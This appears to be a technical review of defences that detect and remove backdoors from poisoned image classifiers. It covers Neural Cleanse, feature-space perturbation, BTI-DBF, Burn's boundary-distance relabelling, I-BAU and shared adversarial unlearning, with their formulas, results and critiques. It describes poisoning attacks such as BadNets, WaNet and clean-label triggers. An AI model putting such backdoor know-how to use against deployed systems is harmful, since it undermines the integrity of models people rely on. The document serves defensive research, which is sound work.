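The condition requires class k to score at least as high as each rival. It omits the constants bₖ in the class scores, but including them would only shift each threshold by a fixed amount. With 2,500 clean images and ten classes, there are 22,500 conditions, but only the hardest image for each rival class matters, so they reduce to nine. The objective is bowl-shaped and the conditions are linear, so the problem has one best solution that standard software can find. Neural Cleanse has no such guarantee, because its search runs through the whole network and can get stuck on a poor candidate.

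If there is only one rival class, the formula for linear classifiers from the previous section gives the shortest s when applied to the hardest example. Suppose three clean examples are 1, 2 and 4 points short of being classified as k, and each unit of movement closes the gap by 2 points. The shortest s then has length 4/2 = 2, and the first two examples do not affect it. One unusual image can therefore make the perturbation much longer, whereas Neural Cleanse can ignore up to 1% of the images.

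To identify the poisoned class, Iwahana and colleagues standardise the perturbation lengths by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then pick the class whose score falls below a cut-off. They tested this on one clean model per benchmark and on models with six backdoors: BadNets, TrojanNN, the blended pattern, WaNet, the input-dependent trigger and LIRA, which learns a trigger too faint to see.

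| Benchmark | Cut-off | Lowest score in the clean model | Poisoned class, over six attacks | Lowest score of any other class in those six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −2.0 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −0.55 |
| GTSRB | −2.0 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −1.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −3.5 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −2.61 |

The method found the right class in all 18 backdoored models, including those with WaNet and the input-dependent trigger, neither of which uses a fixed pixel pattern. But the cut-off depends on the benchmark. With 200 classes, a few will lie two standard deviations below the mean by chance, and a cut-off of −2 would have flagged the clean Tiny ImageNet model. A defender with an unfamiliar dataset would need similar clean models to set the cut-off.

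The argument that s should resemble the trigger's real effect has a gap. Iwahana and colleagues reason that the effect on the features must be small because attackers keep their triggers inconspicuous, but a faint change in the pixels can cause a large change in the features. The distances in *Burn* also suggest that triggers push images well past the boundary, while s is only large enough to bring the hardest clean example to it. The evidence for the resemblance comes from experiments on CIFAR-10 models with known triggers, where the perturbation for the poisoned class correlated strongly, neuron by neuron, with the trigger's true changes to the features.

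To remove the backdoor, they fine-tune the model on the clean examples with the loss

ℓ(f(x), y) + β·ℓ(softmax(W·(h(x) + sₚ) + b), y)

where y is the correct label, sₚ is the perturbation for the poisoned class, W and b are the weights and constants of the last layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The second trains the model to give the right label even when its features have shifted as if the trigger were present. This resembles retraining in Neural Cleanse, except that the correction happens in the features, so the defender never has to draw the trigger.

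With 5% of the training data, the average ASR over the six attacks fell from 99.7% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, from 99.0% to 2.4% on GTSRB and from 99.8% to 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 percentage points, respectively. The highest remaining ASR was 10.9%, for BadNets on CIFAR-10. A rival method achieved a lower average ASR on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. With only 1% of the GTSRB training set as clean data, average accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 70.2%.

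Iwahana and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know the poisoned class by replacing sₚ at each training step with the perturbation for a randomly chosen class. The average ASR still fell to between 3.9% and 4.7% on the three benchmarks, but accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 53.8%, compared with 58.9% when they used only the poisoned class. Identifying the class therefore mainly preserves accuracy, although two of the 18 backdoors kept an ASR of 17% and 20% when random classes were used.

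### BTI-DBF

Xu and colleagues' own method, BTI-DBF, starts from clean images, which a defender has, and never looks for the target class. It identifies the features that the network needs to classify those images. The backdoor should be in the remaining features. Later tests of removal methods often include BTI-DBF, which works in three steps.

1. **Separate the features.** The defender splits the network into an early part A, which computes features, and a late part B, which turns them into scores. A mask m gives each feature a value between 0 and 1. The defender chooses the mask that minimises ℓ(B(m·A(x)), y) − ℓ(B((1 − m)·A(x)), y) over the clean images, so that the network classifies well with the selected features and badly with the rest.
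2. **Generate triggered images.** The defender trains a second network G to alter clean images. The altered image G(x) should keep the selected features of x and change the remaining ones as much as possible, with a limit on how far G(x) can be from x.
3. **Unlearn.** The defender fine-tunes the original model to give both x and G(x) the correct label and similar features. Repeating the second and third steps in turn can improve the result.

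Because G can alter each image differently, BTI-DBF can in principle imitate an input-dependent trigger, but its success depends on the first step. *BAN* (2024) points out that nothing limits the size of the mask, and argues that the optimisation tends to fill it with ones, since adding features helps the network classify clean images. If the mask is all ones, no features are left for the backdoor, and the best G leaves the image unchanged. BAN proposes a modified version that avoids this.

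Triggers that cover the whole image are also hard to recover. *REFINE* (2025) shows an example in which BTI-DBF recovers a BadNets trigger well but, for a blended attack, produces a pattern very different from the real one. *Checkerboard* (2026) introduces a faint trigger that covers the whole image. It reports that the model's predictions for BTI-DBF's generated images were spread about evenly over all classes, so the images had not activated the backdoor.

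### More than one target class

An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and target class. Neural Cleanse allows for this as long as most classes are innocent, because the median mask size is then still typical of an innocent class. If the second mask in the worked example also had size 12, both classes would score 3.8. In practice, Wang and colleagues could detect up to three infected classes out of ten for digits and 24 out of 65 for faces, but detection became very difficult when more than eight of the 43 traffic sign classes were infected.

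The search for patterns still worked even when the outlier test failed. A defender can therefore skip the test and retrain the model on the recovered patterns for all classes. When Wang and colleagues did this for a traffic-sign model with all 43 classes infected, the average attack success rate fell to 2.8%.

When several triggers target the same class, one search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class. Three rounds of searching and retraining reduced the ASR of each to below 5%. If a trigger works only on images of one class, the defender has to search every pair of original and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

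The method of Iwahana and colleagues assumes a single poisoned class, and they leave the case of several to future work. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, their test cannot flag two poisoned classes at once, however short the perturbations for those classes are. The test flags values more than two standard deviations below the mean, and two out of ten numbers cannot both be that low. Fine-tuning with randomly chosen classes might still remove both backdoors, but the experiments covered only models with one backdoor.

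BTI-DBF makes no assumption about the number of target classes, because none of its three steps uses a target label. It could even apply to an "all-to-all" attack, which has no single target class because the trigger makes the model classify images from each class as the next one. To learn which classes the attacker chose, the defender has to run the generated images through the original model and look at its predictions.

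## Can poisoned training examples be found and relabelled by boundary distance?

Defenders who trained a backdoored model themselves still have the poisoned training data. The poisoned images lie unusually far from the model's decision boundary, and pushing one across the boundary usually makes the model predict its correct label. Su and colleagues based a removal method, Burn, on these two findings. The defender measures every training image's distance from the boundary, treats the most distant images as poisoned, and fine-tunes the model on them with the labels it assigns after they cross the boundary.

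Burn requires the poisoned training set, the model's weights and control over further training. It doesn't require a separate set of clean images, or knowledge of the trigger, the target class or the number of poisoned images. It therefore suits someone who collected training images from the web, but not someone who downloaded a finished model.

Others had the idea earlier. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) proposed a defence based on adversarial perturbation that needs no clean data and is meant to work at any poisoning rate. *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was published three months before Burn and describes a very similar method. It counts the small steps an attack needs to change an image's prediction, whereas Burn measures the length of the perturbation, and it relabels the images that need the most steps.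 Its experiments cover several questions that Burn's leave open.

### The first selection

Burn starts with one pass over the training set:

1. Run the DeepFool iteration on each training image x. Record the length l(x) of the perturbation δ and the label that the model gives to x + δ.
2. Sort the images by l(x) and take the top 0.5%, which is 250 images for CIFAR-10.
3. Replace the label of each selected image with the one recorded in the first step.
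4. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and fine-tune another copy on the relabelled images.

The defender uses the perturbation only to find the new label, and trains on the original image x. A frog with a white square therefore keeps its square but is labelled "frog", which makes it a counterexample to the attacker's rule. Leaving the image out of the fine-tuning would be a weaker defence, because the model has already learned the rule and clean images don't contradict it. The white-square backdoors in the Neural Cleanse tests survived retraining on clean images alone.

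### The score in later rounds

The first fine-tuning gives the defender a second clue. The frozen model still classifies a triggered frog as an aeroplane, while the model being cleaned begins to classify it as a frog. On most clean images, the two models should continue to agree. Su and colleagues combine both clues in a score:

BD(x) = l(x) / l_max

PD(x) = 1 − cos(f₀(x), fₜ(x))

S(x) = (1 − w)·BD(x) + w·PD(x)

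BD is the boundary distance divided by the largest distance in the training set. PD, the prediction divergence, compares the frozen model's outputs f₀(x) with the current model's outputs fₜ(x). It is 0 if the two output vectors point in the same direction.

In each of 20 rounds, the defender sorts the whole training set by S. The images with the highest scores get the labels from across the boundary, and those with the lowest scores count as clean and keep the labels they have. The model then trains on both groups for five epochs, or passes through the selected data. Three settings rise in equal steps:

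| Setting | Starting value | Last round | Images, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w of the prediction divergence | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| Suspected examples | 0.5% | 1% | 250 to 500 |
| Presumed clean examples | 2.5% | 5% | 1,250 to 2,500 |

Even the last round of fine-tuning uses only 6% of the training set. The 20 rounds together amount to about four and a half passes over the full set. The defender computes the distances and new labels only once, because they come from the frozen model.

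In an example with invented numbers, a poisoned image of a frog has a boundary distance (BD) of 0.40. A clean image of a ship against an empty sea is very easy to classify and has a BD of 0.50. By distance alone, the clean image looks more suspicious.

| Image | BD | PD early on | S at w = 0.3 | PD at the end | S at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned frog | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
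| Clean ship | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The frog's first score is 0.7·0.40 + 0.3·0.30 = 0.37, which puts it just ahead of the ship. The gap is wide by the end because the two models' predictions for the frog now differ and w gives that difference more weight.

The example assumes that the ship was not in the first selection. If it was, the defender has already trained the model to classify it as something else, perhaps a lorry, and the disagreement between the two models grows for the ship as well. With a PD of 0.90, its final score would be 0.4·0.50 + 0.6·0.90 = 0.74, higher than the frog's. Scoring images this way can thus reinforce the defender's early mistakes. It is unclear how often this happens. Relabelling one poisoned image affects the others because they share a trigger, but a few wrongly relabelled clean images have little in common, so the model may not learn their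 new labels in a few epochs at a low learning rate. Su and colleagues don't discuss the problem.

Dividing by the largest distance also makes the score sensitive to a single image. If one image had a distance ten times the previous maximum, the BD values of the frog and the ship would fall to 0.04 and 0.05. Prediction divergence would then dominate the ranking from the start, whatever balance the schedule for w was meant to set.

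### How well distance separates the two groups

Su and colleagues tested the distance ranking on CIFAR-100 with seven attacks. They report the area under the detection curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image lies farther from the boundary than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| CL (clean-label) | 0.9999 |
| TrojanNN | 0.9983 |
| Dynamic | 0.9389 |
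| Blended | 0.9300 |
| BadNets | 0.9257 |
| LF | 0.9050 |
| SSBA | 0.7993 |

The ranking is nearly perfect for two attacks and good for four. For SSBA, the clean image is farther from the boundary than the poisoned one in about a fifth of all clean-poisoned pairs.

An AUC summarises the whole ranking, but Burn uses only the ends of it. Suppose 45,000 images are clean and 5,000 are poisoned, and 1% of the clean ones lie farther out than any poisoned image. The AUC could still be 0.99, yet those 450 clean images would fill 450 of the 500 places in the suspected group. The share of selected images that carry the trigger would be a more useful figure. Su and colleagues plot the full curves but do not state this share.

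On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, Yin and colleagues' method selected 98.35% of the poisoned images and 1.35% of the clean ones, averaged over five attacks. That is about 4,920 poisoned images and 610 clean ones, so roughly one selected image in nine was clean. To improve the ranking before selection, they multiplied each image's number of attack steps by a factor that is larger when the model's loss responds only weakly to changes in the image, as it tends to for poisoned examples.

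To choose how many images to select, they start with 20% of the training set and reduce the share by two percentage points at a time, training briefly at each step. When the share is too large, many clean images get false labels and accuracy falls within the first few epochs. They stop once accuracy is close to that of the infected model. A defender can follow this rule without knowing the trigger, but needs some trustworthy images to measure accuracy.

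### Does the new label have to be right?

According to Su and colleagues, other unlearning methods don't completely break the link between trigger and target label because they don't restore the correct labels. Their plot shows that the perturbation restores the original label 90% to 96% of the time across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, though the text doesn't state a rate.

Every class in the plot has a rate of at least 90%, which is puzzling. If there is a single target class, such as "aeroplane", the rate for real images of that class should be zero, because an image that has just left a class cannot have that class as its new label. The plot may combine models with different target classes, but the paper doesn't explain this.

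Yin and colleagues found a weaker effect on the same benchmark, reporting only that at least 40% of poisoned images returned to their true label under each of six attacks. The search method may explain part of the difference. They used projected gradient descent, which takes fixed-size steps in the direction that increases the loss, whereas DeepFool moves towards the nearest boundary.

They also tested how much the correct label matters by comparing three treatments of the same selected images: training the model away from the attacker's label, assigning a random label, and assigning the label from across the boundary. The figures are averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10. Before removal, the models had an accuracy of 86.8% and an ASR of 99.7%.

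| Treatment of the suspected examples | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Train away from the attacker's label | 78.52% | 2.77% |
| Random label | 83.24% | 1.26% |
| Label from across the boundary | 84.99% | 0.33% |

Assigning random labels reduced the ASR to about 1%, even though a random label out of ten is seldom correct. Most of the backdoor removal therefore comes from replacing the attacker's label with any other label. The better labels improved accuracy by 1.75 points and reduced the ASR by a further 0.93 points.

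This comparison may understate their value, because a triggered frog that the model calls a truck doesn't count towards the ASR. Random labels could therefore teach the model to misclassify triggered images in new ways without raising the ASR. Accuracy on triggered images would show whether this happens, but neither group reports it alongside clean accuracy and ASR.

### What Burn achieved

Su and colleagues tested Burn on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet against the seven attacks in the table above. They poisoned 10% of the training data by default and used two sizes of ResNet, a common type of image classifier. On CIFAR-100, they report that Burn consistently reduced the ASR to a low level while keeping the model useful. Their plots of these results also include six other removal methods.

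The comparison is uneven because the methods started with different data. The other methods received the backdoored model and clean images amounting to about 5% of the training data. Burn received no clean images, but it had the whole poisoned training set, including thousands of examples containing the trigger. Methods that also start from poisoned data would be a fairer comparison. Yin and colleagues compared their method with three of these on CIFAR-10, and it had the lowest ASR against all six attacks.

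For BadNets on CIFAR-100, Su and colleagues also varied how many images they selected. The middle row is the standard setting.

| Suspected examples | Presumed clean examples | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% to 0.5% | 2.5% to 5% | 65.55% | 5.78% |
| 0.5% to 1% | 1.25% to 2.5% | 61.86% | 5.78% |
| 0.5% to 1% | 2.5% to 5% | 64.42% | 2.52% |
| 0.5% to 1% | 5% to 10% | 66.55% | 1.80% |
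| 1% to 2% | 2.5% to 5% | 62.78% | 2.28% |

Relabelling more images lowers both the ASR and accuracy. Relabelling the largest suspected group instead of the smallest reduces the ASR from 5.78% to 2.28% and accuracy from 65.55% to 62.78%. Most of the drop in ASR comes from the first doubling of the group size. The second lowers the ASR by only 0.24 points and accuracy by 1.64 points.

A larger group of presumed clean images improves both figures, but Su and colleagues kept the smaller group as their standard in case a defender has only part of the training data. The same ASR, 5.78%, appears for two settings, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. All these figures come from one attack on one benchmark.

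### How many relabelled examples are enough?

Burn relabels at most 1% of the training set, so with 10% poisoning it leaves at least nine tenths of the poisoned images with their wrong labels. To test whether this matters, Su and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-100 models for one round on 0 to 50 poisoned images with their correct labels restored.

| Relabelled images | BadNets: accuracy | BadNets: ASR | Blended: accuracy | Blended: ASR |
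|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4% | 90.67% | 69.1% | 99.46% |
| 10 | 63.9% | 34.72% | 64.2% | 45.94% |
| 20 | 64.7% | 25.45% | 64.0% | 26.26% |
| 30 | 63.3% | 12.29% | 63.7% | 3.20% |
| 40 | 62.6% | 10.35% | 64.2% | 2.79% |
| 50 | 61.3% | 5.05% | 63.7% | 2.25% |

Ten relabelled images cut the ASR by more than half. This is plausible, because the model learned the same rule from all the poisoned images, and each relabelled one contradicts that rule. Su and colleagues conclude that about 30 images neutralise the backdoor completely, which is roughly right for the blended pattern but not for BadNets. With 30 images, one BadNets-triggered image in eight still reached the target class, and even 50 images left an ASR of 5%.

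Accuracy also fell, by about five points for the blended pattern after only ten images. Burn uses presumed clean examples to limit this kind of loss.

Both triggers in this experiment are fixed. With SSBA or the input-dependent attack, each image has its own trigger, so correcting the labels of 30 images may have less effect on the others. SSBA's poisoned images are also the hardest to find by distance, so it would have been an informative third case.

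### When the original label was already correct

The poisoned images in a clean-label attack lie extremely far from the decision boundary. Burn finds them almost without error, but then replaces their correct labels with wrong ones.

Relabelling can still reduce the ASR, since a triggered aeroplane labelled "bird" contradicts the rule that the trigger means "aeroplane". But the model could learn from that image either that the trigger no longer means "aeroplane" or that wings mean "bird". Clean aeroplanes with correct labels would steer it towards the first. Burn doesn't guarantee that the presumed clean examples include any, because it selects those examples by their low scores, regardless of class.

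The danger is greater when classes are small. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, which is 1% of the data. A clean-label attacker with one target class cannot poison more than that, so the usual rate of 10% is impossible on this benchmark. If the attacker poisoned the whole class, Burn's final selection of 500 images could in principle include every image in it and leave the class with no correct labels. Losing one class out of 100 would lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the average would hardly show the damage.

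Yu (2026) warns in *InstantForget* that backdoor removal methods in general can fail this way, achieving a low ASR by destroying the target class. Yu therefore reports the clean accuracy of the target class separately. Su and colleagues do not give this figure in their main results, so their low ASR for the clean-label attack does not show whether the target class was damaged.

Yin and colleagues included SIG in their experiments, which Barni and colleagues designed as a clean-label attack, and the ASR fell to 0.33%. However, this was probably not a clean-label test, because they seem to have put the SIG pattern on images of other classes and changed the labels. They report that many SIG images returned to their true label after the perturbation, which cannot happen if the true label is the target label. They also poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, which for a clean-label attack would be every image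 of the target class. Relabelling 98.7% of those images would have ruined accuracy on that class, but overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

Clean-label attacks are a known difficulty for these defences. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the advanced attacks against which defences that work on poisoned data are often ineffective. *Backdoor Defense via Boundary Reconstruction* avoids choosing among the existing labels by moving poisoned examples to an additional "shadow class". A triggered aeroplane would then not become a false example of a bird, but the model could still learn to assign some clean aeroplanes to the new class.

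### When the attacker poisons very few images

Burn always relabels between 0.5% and 1% of the training set. Su and colleagues justify this by arguing that an attack needs a certain poisoning rate to work. Some attacks need much less: Chen and colleagues' attack worked with about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000. On a dataset of that size, Burn would relabel 6,000 images, of which at most 50 could be poisoned and more than 99% would be clean. If the clean images were originally labelled correctly and the model predicted those labels, all their new labels would be wrong.

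The removal might still succeed, because a few dozen correctly relabelled images can have a large effect, but the model would lose accuracy. The 50 images would also have to rank high enough to be found, and a backdoor learned from few examples may leave its triggered images closer to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that their method worked less well at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 5% or 10%. They attribute this to the weaker influence of so few images on the model, which makes poisoned and clean examples harder to tell apart.

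Yin and colleagues also tested the extreme case, where there is no backdoor and every relabelled image is clean. Accuracy fell from 88.28% to 87.26% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 96.18% to 96.40% on GTSRB. Their method can select fewer images when accuracy drops. Burn follows a fixed schedule and has no such check, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to it.

Su and colleagues state that their 1% limit protects against attackers who manipulate the poisoning rate. The experiment they cite varied the share of images the defender selects, not the share the attacker poisons. It supports the limit as a compromise between accuracy and ASR when far more than 1% of the data is poisoned.

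### When clean images lie far from the boundary

Distance to the boundary also measures how easy an image is to classify. Even in a clean model, a typical photograph of a distinctive object, like the ship in the example, can lie far from every other class. Such images may be concentrated in a few classes that look unlike the rest, in which case Burn's mistakes would fall mainly on those classes. Overall accuracy would again hide much of the loss.

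Poisoned images with short distances can also be mistaken for clean ones. They then keep the attacker's label and retrain the backdoor into the model in the next round. Yin and colleagues observed that some poisoned images need only a few attack steps. Prediction divergence should catch many of these once the cleaned model's predictions begin to differ from the frozen model's, but in the early rounds the score depends mostly on distance.

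WaNet would be a useful test of both errors. The enlarged regions around clean images in the Model X-ray experiments suggest that clean images could be unusually far from the boundary in WaNet models. The Burn experiments covered seven attacks but not WaNet. Yin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, where the ASR fell from 100% to 0.28%, so step counts at least distinguished enough poisoned images to weaken the attack.

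An attacker who knows about the method could also try to shorten the distances, for example by adding the trigger to some images without changing their labels, which would weaken the model's association between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. The main Burn experiments do not test this kind of adaptive attack. Su and colleagues name the method's dependence on accurate detection as its main limitation and suggest combining it with other detectors.

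### What the published version leaves untested

The main text reports how often the trigger works after removal, but not whether someone could restore the backdoor. The only version Su and colleagues have posted, dated 14 July 2025, refers to a supplement for the full results on all three benchmarks but does not include it.

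## How can adversarial examples remove a backdoor when the poisoned data are unavailable?

A defender who downloaded a trained model has no poisoned images to relabel, but can make substitutes from clean ones. The defender perturbs clean images until the backdoored model misclassifies them, then trains the model to give the perturbed images their correct labels. If the perturbations affect the model in the same way as the trigger, this training should also weaken the trigger's effect.

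Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, wrote this idea as a single optimisation problem. Given n clean images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the defender looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ max_δ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation δ, of length at most C, that maximizes the loss. The outer step keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The two steps alternate because changing the weights may change which perturbation is worst.

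Adversarial training, the standard protection against adversarial examples, has almost the same form, but it gives each image its own perturbation δᵢ. The version above uses one δ for all images because a trigger like the white square works on all of them. Neural Cleanse also fits this scheme, but it treats the search and the retraining as separate problems and searches class by class. The min-max version only raises the loss for the correct label, so it doesn't require guessing the target class.

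### Do the perturbations resemble the trigger?

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) perturbed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to push them into any wrong class, then looked at which classes they landed in. On a clean model, the perturbed images spread evenly over the wrong classes, with about 11% in each. On models with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40% landed in the target class, whichever of the ten classes that was. The target class also dominated for the other attacks and benchmarks they plotted.

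In the features that enter the last layer, adversarial examples from a backdoored model are also closer to triggered images than those from a clean model are. For WaNet, the average distance between the features of an adversarial example and those of a triggered image was 48.1 with the clean model and 15.9 with the backdoored one. For the blended pattern, it fell from 124.2 to 75.1.

Like the Model X-ray results, this seems to contradict the even spread of labels in *Burn*. This may again be because DeepFool stops at the nearest boundary, while the attack here raises the loss as far as it can within a fixed limit and can push an image past the nearest class into the target class.

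Mu and colleagues also offer a theorem for linear classifiers and a trigger that adds a fixed patch to every image. It sets a lower limit on how much of the adversarial perturbation points in the direction of the patch. They conclude that the two are very similar, but the limit is weaker than that. Even if the classifier separates the clean classes by a very wide margin, it comes to only

(√2 − 1) / √((√2 − 1)² + 1) = 0.38

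This allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the patch. That is still much closer alignment than chance would give, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude.

Their removal method, Progressive Backdoor Erasing, follows directly from the observation:

1. Perturb each clean image to raise the loss for its correct label.
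2. Fine-tune the model on the perturbed images with their correct labels.
3. Fine-tune it again on the unperturbed images to recover clean accuracy.

The clean images come from all classes, so the model trains on trigger-like images with every label, and the trigger stops predicting the target class. Clean-label attacks are no harder to handle, because the defender never has to guess a new label.

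A second version needs the poisoned training set but no clean images. It purifies the model using a random sample of that set, then ranks all the training images by how closely the purified and original models agree on them. The images with the closest agreement form the next sample. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 11.3% after this version, compared with 1.1% after the version with clean images. Mu and colleagues attribute the higher ASR to the few poisoned images that remained in the sample.

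In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended the method to start from a small, partly poisoned set without the rest of the training data. They filter the set more strictly and use the poisoned images they find for further unlearning. As the backdoor fades, the same fine-tuning becomes ordinary adversarial training, which also makes the model more robust to adversarial examples.

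In the original experiments, Mu and colleagues chose the settings of the perturbation separately for each backdoor attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do that, which limits what the experiments prove.

### I-BAU and the moving perturbation

To solve the min-max problem, a defender could use an existing algorithm to compute one perturbation that fools the model on many images, train the model on it, and repeat. When Zeng and colleagues ran this procedure 20 times against BadNets, the ASR fell slowly and erratically, and the runs differed widely. They attribute this partly to the existing algorithm, which adds up perturbations for individual images that can cancel out. They also blame the usual weight update, which is valid only if the inner step finds the worst possible perturbation, because that step finds only an approximation.

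Their own algorithm, I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), corrects for the second problem. (BI-BAU, which comes up in a later section, is a different method.) Let H(δ, θ) be the average loss and δ(θ) the perturbation that the inner step finds for weights θ. A change in the weights affects the loss directly, and also indirectly, because it shifts the best perturbation. The full gradient has a term for each effect:

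∇_θ H + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δ H

At an exact maximum that doesn't touch the length limit, ∇_δ H is zero and the indirect term disappears. If the search stops early, the term matters, but the defender doesn't know dδ/dθ, the rate at which the perturbation shifts with the weights. I-BAU uses the value that this rate would have at an exact maximum, which the implicit function theorem gives as

dδ/dθ = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H

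The result is the implicit hypergradient in the paper's title.

An example with one weight, θ, and one input number, perturbed by δ, shows the effect. Let the loss be H = θδ − δ²/2, with θ = 2. The worst perturbation is δ = θ = 2, where the loss is θ²/2, so the true gradient is θ, or 2. If the search stops at δ = 1.5, the direct term is only 1.5. The indirect term adds 0.5, because ∇_δ H = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and dδ/dθ = 1, and the sum is exactly 2. For a real network, the correction is only approximate. The paper's algorithm listing has the opposite sign on the indirect term, which would give 1 here, but this is probably a misprint because the derivation has the correct sign.

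Zeng and colleagues prove that the error in I-BAU's computed gradient shrinks as the inner search runs longer, provided that the loss is strongly convex in the perturbation. Deep networks do not meet this condition. It is also an odd condition because the search maximises the loss, so strong concavity would be the natural assumption.

The other question is whether protection on the defender's clean images extends to new images. For a linear classifier, the chance that the perturbation fools the model on a new image is, with probability at least 1 − ξ, no more than

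R + 2C_θ(χ + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

Here R is the share of the clean set on which the perturbation succeeds or comes close, and C_θ and χ are upper limits on the size of the weights and the length of the images. For ξ = 0.05, the last term is 0.05 with 5,000 clean images but 0.37 with 100. With 100 images, fooling the model on more than a third of new images would therefore be consistent with the guarantee, even if the perturbation never succeeded on the clean set. The version for neural networks also tightens as n grows, but it includes the product of all the layers' norms, which can make it very loose.

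Sharing one perturbation across images gives a tighter theoretical limit. With separate perturbations, the limit's middle term has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that factor is about 55. However, the guarantee for a shared perturbation applies only to a fixed pattern of length C or less added to every image. It does not cover WaNet or input-dependent triggers, although I-BAU may still weaken them in practice.

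### Why plain adversarial training falls short

Ordinary adversarial training gives every image its own perturbation, so it can in principle imitate an input-dependent trigger. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this training on backdoored Tiny ImageNet models in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*. Clean accuracy fell from about 56% to between 46% and 47%. The ASR dropped to 2.5% for BadNets, but was still 13.7% for LF and 38.0% for the blended pattern.

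Both failures occur because the search picks the perturbation that raises the loss most for each image, whether or not it is related to the trigger. The model then has to fit many difficult images, which lowers its clean accuracy. If few of the perturbations resemble the trigger, the backdoor also remains.

Progressive Backdoor Erasing is similar to this plain procedure, but Mu and colleagues report an ASR of 1.2% for the blended pattern on Tiny ImageNet, with accuracy falling by less than one point. Their final fine-tuning on clean images probably helps preserve accuracy. The perturbation settings they chose for each attack may partly explain the lower ASR.

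Adversarial training from the start doesn't solve the problem either if the training data are poisoned. Wei and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues, who found that this training can make a model more vulnerable to backdoors.

### Shared adversarial examples

Wei and colleagues avoid much of this wasted effort by keeping a frozen copy of the backdoored model, f₀, and comparing it with the model under repair, f. They define a shared adversarial example as a perturbed image that both models assign to the same wrong class. Suppose "aeroplane" is the target class and the defender perturbs four images of frogs:

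| Perturbed frog | Backdoored model f₀ | Model under repair f | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | aeroplane | aeroplane | yes |
| B | frog | truck | no |
| C | aeroplane | truck | no |
| D | aeroplane | frog | no |

Image A could be a triggered image on which the backdoor still works. f₀ classifies image B correctly, so the original backdoor did not work on it. Image C might contain the trigger, but f predicts "truck", so the attack has already failed. f now classifies image D correctly. Therefore only image A needs further unlearning, whereas plain adversarial training would also train on B and C.

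A limit on the ASR follows from the argument in three steps. Let x̃ be the triggered version of an image x with correct label y, and let t be the target class. The argument applies only to images from other classes, and assumes that the defender's search allows perturbations as large as the change from x to x̃.

1. If the backdoor works on f, then f(x̃) = t, which is not y. The trigger is then one of the allowed perturbations that fool f. The ASR therefore cannot exceed the adversarial risk, the share of images for which at least one allowed perturbation fools f.
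2. Now take only the images on which the trigger worked originally, so that f₀(x̃) = t. If it still works, f(x̃) = f₀(x̃) = t, and x̃ is a shared adversarial example. For these images, the defender can ignore every other kind.
3. For the few images on which the trigger originally failed, the defender continues to count all adversarial examples. Adding the two groups gives a new risk, R_sub, with ASR ≤ R_sub ≤ adversarial risk.

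Suppose there are 100 such images and the trigger originally worked on 98. For 80 of the 100, some allowed perturbation fools f. Only 10 of the 98 have a shared adversarial example, and one of the other two images has an ordinary adversarial example. The ASR on these images is then at most 11%, whereas the first step alone would only limit it to 80%.

A defender can't compute R_sub, because that requires knowing the target class and the images on which the trigger worked. Wei and colleagues therefore count only shared adversarial examples, across all the clean images. This is a reasonable approximation when the original ASR is close to 100%, but it is no longer a strict bound. If the search misses some shared examples, the measured risk will be too low.

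Their method, Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), has its own inner and outer steps. The inner step looks for a perturbation that raises the loss of both models while keeping their predictions similar. The outer step trains f on the clean images and adds a penalty for each perturbed image that f₀ misclassifies:

−log(1 − p(x + δ))

where p is the probability that f gives to the wrong class chosen by f₀. At p = 0.9 the penalty is 2.30, and at p = 0.1 it is 0.11. The target class is never an input to the method. If both models call a perturbed frog a truck because of an ordinary weakness, SAU unlearns that as well.

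Wei and colleagues tested which step matters more by replacing each in turn with the corresponding step of plain adversarial training. Each cell shows clean accuracy and ASR on Tiny ImageNet.

| Inner step | Outer step | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | SAU | 50.6%, 0.3% | 51.5%, 0.0% | 51.3%, 0.7% |
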